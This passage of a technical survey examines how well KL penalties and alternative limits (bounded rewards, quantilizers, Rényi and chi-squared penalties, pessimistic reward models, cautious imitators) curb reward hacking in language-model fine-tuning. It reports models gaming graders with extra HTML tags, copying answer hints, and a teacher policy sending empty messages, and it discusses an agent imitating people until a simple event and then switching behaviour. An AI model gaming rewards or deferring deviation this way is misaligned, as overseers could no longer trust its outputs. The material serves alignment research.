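Their proposed explanation is that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the gain. When training continued after the reward had leveled off, the policy moved to flatter regions, and the proxy reward model scored the policy's responses more accurately. Each reset then started a new round of training from there. Their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions rather than tokens, so the evidence that the explanation applies to language models is mainly experimental.

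Resets also require many more training steps, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They didn't always help, either. In tests on general instructions with three sizes of Qwen 2.5, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty by half a percentage point for the smallest model, but lost by half a point and 3.6 points for the larger two. A method that penalizes steep gradients directly, without any KL penalty, did best at all three sizes.

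Ackermann and colleagues also observed severe reward hacking with a reward that cannot be heavy-tailed, because it is a grade from 1 to 5. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems, and another language model graded each answer. Without a penalty, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. In a similar run, the 0.5B model learned to add extra brackets and HTML tags that inflated its grades. A KL penalty prevented the collapse in the 1.5B model, which reached 55.5 percent accuracy. The gradient method reached 67.8 percent.

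## Whether bounded rewards or stricter limits restore the guarantee

The heavy-tail theorem relies on some responses having enormous rewards and on a policy being able to make those responses far more common while barely increasing the KL divergence. Developers can remove the enormous rewards by bounding the score. They can also replace the KL limit with one that is more sensitive to large density ratios, or train the reward model to give low scores to responses it has little evidence about.

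### Bounding the reward

If every score lies between 0 and 1, the theorem cannot apply. The average of such a score changes by at most √(KL/2), so at 0.0003 nats the average proxy reward can rise by at most 0.012. A bound therefore ensures that no rare response can have a reward large enough to outweigh everything else, which is part of what step 4 of the original argument was missing.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a bounded reward called Preference as Reward, or PAR. It compares the score r of the policy's response with the score r₀ of a base-model response to the same prompt:

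new reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

Developers commonly train reward models so that this expression predicts how often people would prefer the first response to the second. PAR's reward is therefore the estimated probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the base model's. Equal scores give a reward of 0.5, a lead of 3 points gives 0.95, and a lead of a million points gives almost exactly 1.

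Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples, handling the reward in several ways. Another language model compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before PPO. The win rates below correct for response length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
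| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its ceiling depended on a running average of the policy's scores, so the ceiling rose as the scores rose.

These results are good evidence for bounded rewards, but not necessarily for the heavy-tail explanation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and large rewards made the critic unstable. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Without PAR, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, and all the runs in the table kept a small KL penalty. Fu and colleagues found that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint, so its main benefit was giving developers more time to stop training before the policy got worse.

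### When extreme scores are real

A bound is harder to justify if true utility has extreme values of its own. Suppose developers score a trading agent by its profit, and the base policy always earns nothing. PAR would rank three strategies like this:

| Strategy | Average profit | Average PAR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 1 every time | 1 | 0.731 |
| Earn 10,000 once in 1,000 times, otherwise nothing | 10 | 0.501 |
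| Earn 1 in 999 of 1,000 cases, lose 10,000 in the other | −9 | 0.730 |

The most profitable strategy gets the lowest reward. The losing strategy gets almost as much reward as the safe one, because a loss of 10,000 lowers its reward barely more than a loss of 10 would.

Developers could use wider bounds, but this weakens the guarantee. If scores range from −10,000 to 10,000, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats guarantees only that the average score moves by at most about 4,500 points. Bounded rewards make most sense when developers believe that extreme scores are mistakes.

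### Hacking a reward of 0 or 1

Even a reward that is never large can be wrong. Moya and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, rewrite strings of digits according to a set of rules. An automatic checker gave each answer a reward of 0 or 1 based only on its last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right final digits and the wrong digits before them, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer.

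They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent answers that the checker would reject. They then trained it on the checker's reward for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the final model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

The reward did not favor correct answers over hacks. Moya and colleagues show that, in a simplified model with one response of each kind, the more common accepted response becomes even more common relative to the other.

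This collapse doesn't require much divergence. If the model's initial rates matched the mixture, the final rates could occur at a KL of about 1.1 nats per response, far less than the 8 nats Ziegler and colleagues allowed in one experiment. The hacks were already common, so making them nearly universal only multiplies their probability by about 3.2.

A stronger KL penalty would have limited the change. In their appendix, Moya and colleagues show that if training starts at the base model and follows the exact gradient of the penalized objective, the KL never exceeds the increase in acceptance divided by the penalty coefficient β. An initial acceptance rate of 60 percent can rise by at most 0.4, so setting β to 4 would keep the KL at or below 0.1 nats.

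A KL penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction. At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, the rate of hacks could still rise from 30 to 51 percent, or the rate of correct answers could fall from 30 to 11 percent.

They also prove that no penalty calculated only from the policy, the base model and the checker's rewards can guarantee an improvement. Suppose someone swapped the labels on all accepted answers, so that correct answers counted as hacks and hacks as correct. The checker would give the same rewards, so training would make the same updates. Any update that made hacks rarer under the original labels would make correct answers rarer under the swapped ones.

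The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible labeling. A penalty may still work on a particular task, and extra information about correctness can help. When Moya and colleagues properly checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct training, the final model answered 95.2 percent of test questions correctly. Checking all the accepted answers raised this to 97.2 percent.

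### Capping the density ratio

Another remedy leaves the reward unchanged and strengthens step 2 of the argument, which says that the two distributions stay close. Capping the density ratio at C means no response can be more than C times as likely as under the base model. The same limit holds for any kind of output, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the responses it includes.

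A policy under this cap has a KL of at most ln C, because KL is an average of log ratios. The table compares each cap with a KL limit of ln C, for an output with a base probability of one in a million.

| Cap C | Highest probability under the cap | ln C | Highest probability under a KL limit of ln C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 in a million | 0.095 nats | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2 in a million | 0.69 nats | 6.8% |
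| 10 | 10 in a million | 2.3 nats | 20% |
| 100 | 100 in a million | 4.6 nats | 38% |

*Quantilizers* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proposes a policy that obeys such a cap. A quantilizer ranks the base model's responses by proxy reward and samples from a top fraction of them, such as the top 1 percent, in their original proportions. With the top 1 percent, each response is at most 100 times as likely as under the base model. So if a kind of harm averages h per response under the base model, it averages at most 100h under the quantilizer, even if the harm is heavy-tailed and nobody has measured it.

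Among all policies with a cap of 100, this quantilizer also has the highest average proxy reward. In the power-law example, where a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows any average, a cap of 100 allows the average to rise by at most 5.5, and a cap of 1.1 allows at most 0.05. Any cap limits the rise to a finite amount whenever the base model's average reward is finite.

Sampling can't confirm that a trained policy stays under a cap on the probability ratio, because the sample may miss the response with the largest ratio. But best-of-n sampling always stays under a cap of n, because a response can be chosen only if it is among the n drawn, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability. Choosing the best of 16 therefore makes a one-in-a-million output at most 16 times as common. The known KL limit for best-of-16, 1.84 nats, would by itself allow that output's probability to reach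 17 percent.

A cap on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the base model's restricts rare good responses as much as rare bad ones. If the base model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, a policy with a cap of 100 finds one in at most 1 percent of attempts.

The cap must also apply to the whole response, since the ratios of its tokens multiply.

A cap does little to limit hacks that are already common. In the digit task, a cap of 3.3 would have allowed accuracy to fall from 30 percent to 2.2 percent.

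### Penalties between KL and a cap

Rényi divergences form a family that runs from KL to the ratio cap. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = ln(average of (density ratio)^(α−1)) / (α − 1)

where the average is over the fine-tuned policy's responses. It approaches KL as α approaches 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity.

At order 2, the formula averages the density ratio before taking the logarithm, so a ratio of 12,000 enters the average as 12,000. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, which is 9.4 in this case. Making a one-in-a-million output 12,000 times as common produces a KL of 0.1 nats but an order-2 divergence of 5 nats. The table gives the highest rate that a limit of 0.1 nats permits for the same output.

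| Order of the divergence | Highest rate per million responses |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 12,000 |
| 2 | 325 |
| 4 | 24 |
| Infinite (ratio cap) | 1.1 |

An order-2 limit also controls the average of many heavy-tailed rewards. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average can change by at most σ√(exp(D₂) − 1), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the base model. In the power-law example, the average can rise by at most 0.28 at 0.1 nats. This bound requires σ to be finite. If the probability of a reward above t fell like 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and the average reward could be arbitrarily large under an order-2 limit but not under a cap.

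Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the rise in average reward for every order above 1, for rewards on their θ scale, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The limit grows with the divergence raised to the power 1/θ. The scale covers many heavy tails but not power laws. The limit also stays above zero when the divergence is zero, even though the policy can't have changed. It therefore rules out infinite proxy reward but doesn't guarantee that a small divergence means a small change.

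They also derive the policy that gets the most reward within a Rényi limit of order α. It drops all responses whose reward r is below some threshold t and multiplies the probability of each other response by a number proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)). At order 2, this multiplier grows linearly with reward above the threshold, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. As the order goes to infinity, every response above the threshold gets the same multiplier, so the policy becomes Taylor's quantilizer.

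To test these penalties, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a small reward model's scores and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true utility. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which left the ranking of responses unchanged. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With penalties of order 2 to 10, the score usually rose and then leveled off.

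A second experiment produced extreme scores without transforming the reward. It passed the policy's tokens directly to a reward model without the prompt, a setup in which nonsense can score very highly. Under the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell. Under penalties of order 2 and 4, the two scores tended to rise together and then leveled off.

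All these runs used the same penalty strength, β = 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL, so the Rényi runs penalized any given policy at least as heavily as the KL runs did. A KL penalty with a larger β might have prevented some of the same failures. The experiments support stricter control of large ratios, but they don't show how much of the benefit a better-tuned KL penalty would also provide.

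### Penalizing responses the data does not cover

The chi-squared divergence is closely related to the order-2 Rényi divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) defines the chi-squared divergence as half the average of (density ratio − 1)² under the base model. The paper uses it to address limited data rather than heavy tails. If people have compared only responses from the base model, a reward model trained on those comparisons may be badly wrong about responses that the base model rarely gives.

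The policy's average density ratio limits how much those errors can matter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most

√(average density ratio × mean squared error under the base model)

For example, suppose a reward model is exactly right except that it overrates one response by 100 points, and the base model gives that response one time in a million. The reward model's root-mean-square error under the base model is only 0.1. If the policy gives that response 1 percent of the time, the average error rises to 1 point and the average density ratio to about 101. The KL is just 0.08 nats, so it barely reflects these increases.

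Huang and colleagues apply this to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Their version, χPO, replaces the log density ratio in DPO's formula with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to using chi-squared and KL penalties together.

If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty makes no response more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as before. With a KL penalty alone, the factor can be as high as exp(R/β). When R/β is 10, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. With bounded rewards, a chi-squared penalty therefore has much the same effect as capping the probability ratio.

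Huang and colleagues also prove that their method can earn nearly as much true reward as some other policy, given a number of comparisons proportional to that policy's average density ratio. For ordinary DPO, the required number can depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if the data covers a good policy well.

The label-swapping argument doesn't apply here because the preference data contains information about true reward. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard model based on that reward, that the reward has a fixed range, and that the language model can represent the best penalized policy. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of the reward. If most labelers prefer confident false answers, collecting more of their judgments won't fix the problem.

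### A pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model so that the policy doesn't need a KL penalty. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it further:

1. For each prompt, draw several responses from a base policy and select the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower the selected responses' scores relative to those of a reference policy.
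3. At the same time, penalize the reward model for predicting the human comparisons less accurately.

If the reward model overrates a response without support from the data, step 2 can lower the score with little loss of accuracy. If people did prefer responses of that kind, lowering the score would make the predictions worse, so step 3 counteracts the change.

Selecting responses with the adjusted reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 percent on a Reddit dataset. The researchers then trained a policy using PPO without a KL term. The policy ended far from the starting distribution in KL, but it performed about as well as or better than DPO and χPO on summaries. It scored significantly higher than the other methods on movie reviews, where the true reward was available.

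Good behavior therefore doesn't require a small KL, at least on these tasks. The pessimistic model is meant to make step 4 true without keeping the policy near the base model. Its theoretical guarantee applies only to policies whose responses the dataset covers, and Xu and colleagues' method still depends on the comparisons being a good guide to what people want. If a policy trained this way finds an error that the fine-tuning missed, no KL penalty limits how often the policy exploits it.

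### Measuring the states an agent visits

Most of these limits compare the probabilities of responses. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that for an agent acting over many steps, developers should compare both the situations (states) it reaches and the actions it takes in them.

A driving agent might make 10,000 steering decisions on a trip and follow the base policy in all but one. Halfway through, it always swerves off the road, which the base policy would do at that point one time in a million. The KL divergence is 13.8 nats for the trip but averages only 0.0014 nats per decision, even though the agent spends half the trip off the road and the base policy almost never leaves it.

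Conversely, an agent's actions can diverge at every step while the car follows nearly the same path, for example if the agent makes small steering corrections in a different rhythm. A penalty on differences in actions would discourage this harmless change.

Their theory uses the correlation c between proxy reward and true utility across the states and actions of the base policy. If both are in standard deviations from their base averages and c is positive, then

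rise in true utility ≥ (rise in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) · χ²)) / c

where χ² is the fine-tuned policy's average density ratio minus 1, calculated over states and actions. The formula guarantees an improvement when the proxy reward rises by enough relative to the divergence. Unlike a KL limit alone, it therefore says something about the direction of the change, because it assumes that the proxy was at least somewhat accurate to begin with.

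The digit task shows how demanding this condition can be. At the initial rates, the checker's reward and correctness would have a correlation of 0.53. Training raised the reward by 0.80 standard deviations, but the formula would subtract 1.24 from that gain, so it does not guarantee any improvement in correctness, which fell.

In four settings, including training on human preferences, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a chi-squared penalty on states and actions reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty on actions. Including states matters less for a chatbot that writes a single answer, because the state is just the prompt and the text so far. A limit on the whole response already limits how often the model produces any such partial text.

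## Long responses and unfamiliar situations

Suppose a base model starts 1 percent of its answers in French, and any answer that starts in French continues in French. A fine-tuned policy that always starts in French and otherwise copies the base model will write every answer in French. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln 100, or 4.6 nats per response, all of it from the first token. This averages 0.0046 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer and 0.00046 over a 10,000-token answer.

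Once the text is in French, the two models continue it identically, so the later tokens add nothing to the total divergence. The per-token average can therefore be low even when the change in behavior is complete and lasting.

Real models also have points where one token decides much of what follows. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for these points in GPT-3.5 by taking one response to a question, substituting likely alternatives for each token, and having the model write many continuations from each alternative. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely final answer until token 34, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of the decisive tokens were punctuation marks.

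*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from school mathematics. It compares Llama-3.2-3B with a version that researchers had altered to weaken its preference for common tokens. On one problem, the original model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. The altered model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. This doesn't prove that the one token made the difference, because the altered model also wrote the rest of the solution.

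### Swapping a few tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes a model's next-token distributions. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and a version trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe.

They measured the change at each token position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. Its value is the same whichever distribution comes first and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In responses to AIME 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL.

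These figures come from distributions limited to the most likely tokens, which together make up 70 percent of the probability. This can hide changes. For example, if a token's probability rises from 75 to 99 percent, the two limited distributions are identical because each contains only that token. But when the researchers estimated the full distributions, the changes were still concentrated in few positions. Training on written solutions instead of rewards changed many more positions.

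The researchers then let the base model write responses, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. After a set number of swaps, the base model finished the response alone. They also ran the experiment in reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses. The table gives the average number of tokens that actually changed in each response and the effect on accuracy.

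| Trained model and test | Trained model's tokens in base responses | Accuracy | Base model's tokens in trained responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 26% to under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 13% to under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 45% to under 8.5% |
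| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed steadily with the number of swaps. This is more informative than the finding that enough swaps turn one model into something like the other, which is expected because the swaps target the places where the models disagree. Even swapping only the first few tokens had a measurable effect, although the original model wrote everything after them. Most of the tokens substituted from the base model looked reasonable, so a reader might not have noticed where the response went wrong.

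Training rarely made an improbable token likely. At positions with a large divergence, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and 90 percent for SimpleRL. If 38 important tokens in a 1,000-token response each became twice as likely, and these tokens accounted for the whole change, the response's log density ratio would be 26 nats, or 0.026 per token.

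That calculation is only an illustration, because Meng and colleagues measured Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than KL. They also worked mostly on mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin an answer. Fewer tokens may matter this much in casual conversation.

### Two policies close to the same base model

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that keeping a policy close to the base model doesn't guarantee that it will behave like the people whose text the base model learned from. A base model predicts what people would do, and it can give some probability to actions they would never take.

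Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes the company's backups. A base model trained on the engineer's records has too little data to rule out deletion, so it gives deletion a probability of 5 percent. The engineer's KL divergence from the base model is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. A fine-tuned policy that copies the base model exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But the policy sometimes deletes the backups, which the engineer never does, so its divergence from the engineer is infinite.

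KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, for example, they are at most two miles apart. Cohen and colleagues show that the fine-tuned policy's divergence from the trusted person can be infinite, however close both are to the base model.

The policy's divergence from the engineer is infinite only if the engineer's probability of deleting the backups is exactly zero. If that probability were one in a billion, the divergence would be only 0.84 nats. Training can make this divergence much larger. A policy that always deletes the backups diverges by 3.0 nats from the base model and by 20.7 nats from that engineer.

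The problem comes from the direction of the divergence. Training a model to predict people reduces the KL divergence of people's behavior from the model's predictions, which is not very sensitive to the probability the model gives to things people never do. A reward-seeking policy can then do those things more often.

### Why simple behavior needs little KL

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized base model that uses Solomonoff induction, a way of predicting a sequence by considering every computer program that might have produced it. Before seeing any data, the predictor gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then raises the weights of programs that predict the data well and lowers the others. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

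An agent uses this predictor as its base model. Trusted people chose the first actions in the record, and the agent chooses later ones to maximize a reward. The theorem applies when an event occurs for the first time, such as the agent being about to send its first email to the White House. From that point, some policy can earn nearly the highest reward possible according to the predictor while keeping its KL divergence from the base model below a fixed limit. The limit does not depend on how long the agent keeps acting or how safely the people behaved.

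The argument has four steps:

1. For any program that predicts the people, there is another that makes the same predictions until the new event and then maximizes reward. Before the event, the two fit the data equally well, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
2. The second program is only a little longer. It needs code to recognize the event and search for high-reward actions. Such a search can be simple to write even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe.
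3. If this code adds n bits, programs that switch to maximizing reward have at least 2^(−n) of the predictor's total weight. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−n) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.
4. The policy's density ratio is then at most 2^n for any sequence, so its KL divergence from the base model is at most n · ln 2, or 0.69n nats.

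(The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit of 1.44n nats.)

Four things determine n:

- The length of the shortest program that computes the reward. This is very short if the agent just adds up numbers it receives.
- The length of the shortest program that recognizes the new event.
- The length of the shortest program for a number that tells the search when to stop. The number is the target reward multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to everything so far. Cohen and colleagues find this term harder to interpret, but the target can be adjusted to make the number simpler.
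- A constant for the remaining code, such as the search procedure and Bayes' rule, which updates the weights.

Most of the KL divergence accumulated over the agent's lifetime comes from switching to the new behavior. After the switch, the policy's actions match the predictions of some of the predictor's programs, so those programs gain weight and later actions add little divergence. Similarly, in the French example, starting in French is unlikely, but continuing in French is not.

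More training data helps surprisingly little. The simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof treats reaching a particular time step as an event. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, such as "one trillion", so reaching a very distant time step can still be a simple event. An agent could imitate people until such an event occurs, saving its KL budget, and then behave differently.

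The proof doesn't show that the next simple event will come soon. It might come long after any real agent would have stopped running. For more practical evidence, the paper cites self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from very large datasets.

The KL limit could also be large for a short conversation. If the extra code took 100 bytes, or 800 bits, the limit would be 555 nats. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate this much after 55,500 tokens. A total budget of 10 nats would not guarantee that the agent could always switch, but it would let the agent switch in about 1.8 percent of runs and copy the base model in the rest.

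Replacing KL with total variation distance would make the problem worse. With a limit of 0.01 on that distance, a policy could follow the highest-reward plan 1 percent of the time, no matter how unlikely the plan was under the base model. This holds even if the base model copied the trusted person perfectly. A finite KL at least rules out any action that had zero probability under the base model.

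### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained to predict text. They fine-tuned a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, and the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode lasted 256 tokens across both speakers.

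The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked. Either the penalty no longer constrained the policy once it found a high reward, or it stopped the policy from learning. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode. At each token, one of the policy's outputs set how much of the remaining budget to use. They raised the total budget gradually during training to a final value of 10 or 20 nats.

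With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These led the student to send empty replies, which the rating model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Because these exchanges used few tokens, the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them.

Most of the KL went into the first few silent messages. Once the conversation contained a pattern of silence, the base model was also likely to continue it, so staying silent required little additional KL. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't reliably establish the pattern or switch to single spacing, but it still used nearly all of the budget on attempts to keep the conversation empty.

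GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts with no information about the reward. It chose the original model over the 10-nat teacher 84.7 percent of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 88.7 percent of the time. Between the two teachers, it chose the one with the smaller budget 82.3 percent of the time.

Next, the researchers doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without changing the total KL budgets, which halved the average KL allowed per token, and trained the policies further. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and increased with the 20-nat budget. It should have fallen if the per-token average determined how strange the teacher's behavior was.

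The 10-nat policy in a 256-token episode and the 20-nat policy in a 512-token episode have the same average allowance, 0.039 nats per token, but the second can establish a lasting pattern of silence much more reliably. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should look at the total divergence rather than the average per token.

They also doubt that silence was common in the original data. A policy that always shows a behavior with a base probability of one in 22,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats. They think a teacher would repeatedly ignore a student in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. If so, the policy diverged more from the human behavior in the data than from the model's predictions of that behavior.

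This is a guess about the data rather than a measurement, and it works better for a policy that shows the behavior every time. If the policy were repeatedly silent in only half its episodes, that behavior would have to occur in fewer than about one in two billion real conversations to imply a divergence above 10 nats.

### What the theorem leaves open

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and real language models may not share its preference for short programs. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate this preference. They also see Solomonoff induction as an ideal of careful, open-minded prediction, so a failure in that case makes them worry about increasingly good predictors.

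However, a real predictor wouldn't have enough computing power to run the enormous search in the second program, so its prediction of a reward-maximizing agent would be much cruder. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, and ordinary training might not produce it.

The teacher experiment supports the idea that training can exploit a simple pattern in a predictive base model, but it doesn't test whether the highest-reward behavior is usually simple. Staying silent is simple regardless of its reward, and it happened to earn a high reward here. The resulting teacher was also merely unhelpful, not dangerous.

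A peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. Its abstract describes all leading language models as having a KL penalty for diverging from a purely predictive model, but many reasoning models are now trained without such a penalty.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The reader suggested checking whether a response looks normal at several scales, from individual tokens to a summary of the whole text.

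A KL limit on the whole response also limits the divergence between summaries of responses, because, by the data-processing inequality, summarizing can't increase the divergence between two models. A separate limit on summaries would therefore have to be stricter to add any protection, and it would still compare the policy with the base model rather than with a trusted person.

### An imitator that asks for help

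Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictive base model with a more cautious imitator. This imitator keeps its most plausible hypotheses about a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than averaging over all its hypotheses.

Suppose two hypotheses remain. One is that the person gives advice 90 percent of the time and otherwise stays silent, and the other is that the person always gives advice. The imitator then gives advice 90 percent of the time, never stays silent, and asks the person what to do the remaining 10 percent of the time.

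In an unfamiliar situation, plausible hypotheses often make different predictions, so the imitator asks for help more often. In the same situation, the ordinary predictor would keep some probability on actions the person would never take.

The imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least some number α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is small enough, the true description of the person remains in the set forever with high probability. While it is there, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does.

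This solves the problem with the triangle inequality. Lowering the reference probability of an action can only increase the log density ratio, so the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the person. Limiting the divergence from the imitator to 10 nats therefore also limits the divergence from the person to 10 nats, even though nobody knows the person's exact probabilities. The policy also can't take any action that the person would never take.

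The policy must also be able to ask for help, because the imitator's hypotheses could disagree so completely that every action has a probability of zero. Any policy that acted anyway would then have an infinite KL divergence.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post about the imitator, explains that the proof assumes the true description of the person has some weight from the start. The post also reports that requests for help rapidly become less frequent. More precisely, the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is finite, even over infinite time. A request probability of 1/√t at time t would meet this condition and still give about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

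Nobody has a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. If all the models missed the same possibility, their agreement would give false confidence.

The imitator could also prevent useful behavior that people wouldn't think of. One LessWrong reader objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if developers can extend a reward to new situations, they may also be able to extend an idea of normal behavior. The first reader thought rewards would extend further, since people can recognize a cure for malaria, for example, even if they would never have taken the steps that produced it.

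Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect their approach to allow somewhat superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible.

Xu and colleagues apply a similar caution to rewards instead of actions by using a pessimistic reward model. In their experiments, a KL penalty improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but policies trained on the pessimistic one did better without the penalty.

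## Prompts unlike the training set

The cautious imitator asks for help in unfamiliar situations, but an ordinary language model answers whatever prompt it receives. After release, nearly all prompts are new, and the average KL in the training log doesn't include them. Even among the prompts it does include, a few can have very large divergences while the average stays small.

### What an average over prompts can hide

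Let D(x) be the KL divergence of the fine-tuned policy from the base model on prompt x. The earlier limits on how many training prompts can have a large divergence are cases of Markov's inequality:

share of training prompts with D(x) ≥ t is at most (average KL) / t

Prompts with a KL divergence of at least t add at least t times their share of all prompts to the average. KL is never negative, so other prompts can't offset this contribution. The table applies this to an average KL of 0.1 nats. Its last column applies the event bound, kl(p, q) ≤ KL, to each prompt separately.

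| Divergence on a prompt | Largest share of prompts that can reach it | Highest rate there of an output with a base rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 1% | 76% |
| 13.8 nats | 0.7% | 100% |
| 100 nats | 0.1% | 100% |

The shares in the table are possible. In a training set of 33,000 prompts, 33 could have a divergence of 100 nats each, or one prompt could have a divergence of 3,300 nats.

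Concentrating the change on a few prompts produces a rare output less often overall than spreading it evenly. With an average KL divergence of 0.1 nats, a policy could give a one-in-a-million output in 1.2 percent of all responses by changing equally on every prompt, but in only 0.7 percent by making the output certain on a few prompts. However, anyone who sends one of those few prompts gets the output every time.

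A developer can look for such prompts by recording the divergence for each prompt as well as the average. A small sample of prompts can easily miss them, just as a small sample of responses can miss a rare output.

### Small differences with uneven effects

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how unevenly a small average difference can be spread across prompts. They ran the same weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without fine-tuning, using different software and number formats, which round numbers differently and so produce slightly different next-token probabilities. They compared only the first token of each answer to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

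Switching from a 32-bit number format to the 16-bit format BF16 produced an average KL of 0.0008 nats and changed the most likely token on 9 of 500 questions (1.8 percent). All nine were among the 39 questions where the two leading tokens were nearly tied, so the most likely token changed on 23.1 percent of those.

These changes don't require a large divergence on the 39 questions. If two tokens have probabilities of 51 and 49 percent and then swap probabilities, the divergence is 0.0008 nats, the same as the average. The swap barely affects how often a model that samples its tokens picks each one, but it changes the output every time under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely token. The guarantees for a small KL concern responses drawn at random from the two distributions, so they don't apply to greedy decoding.

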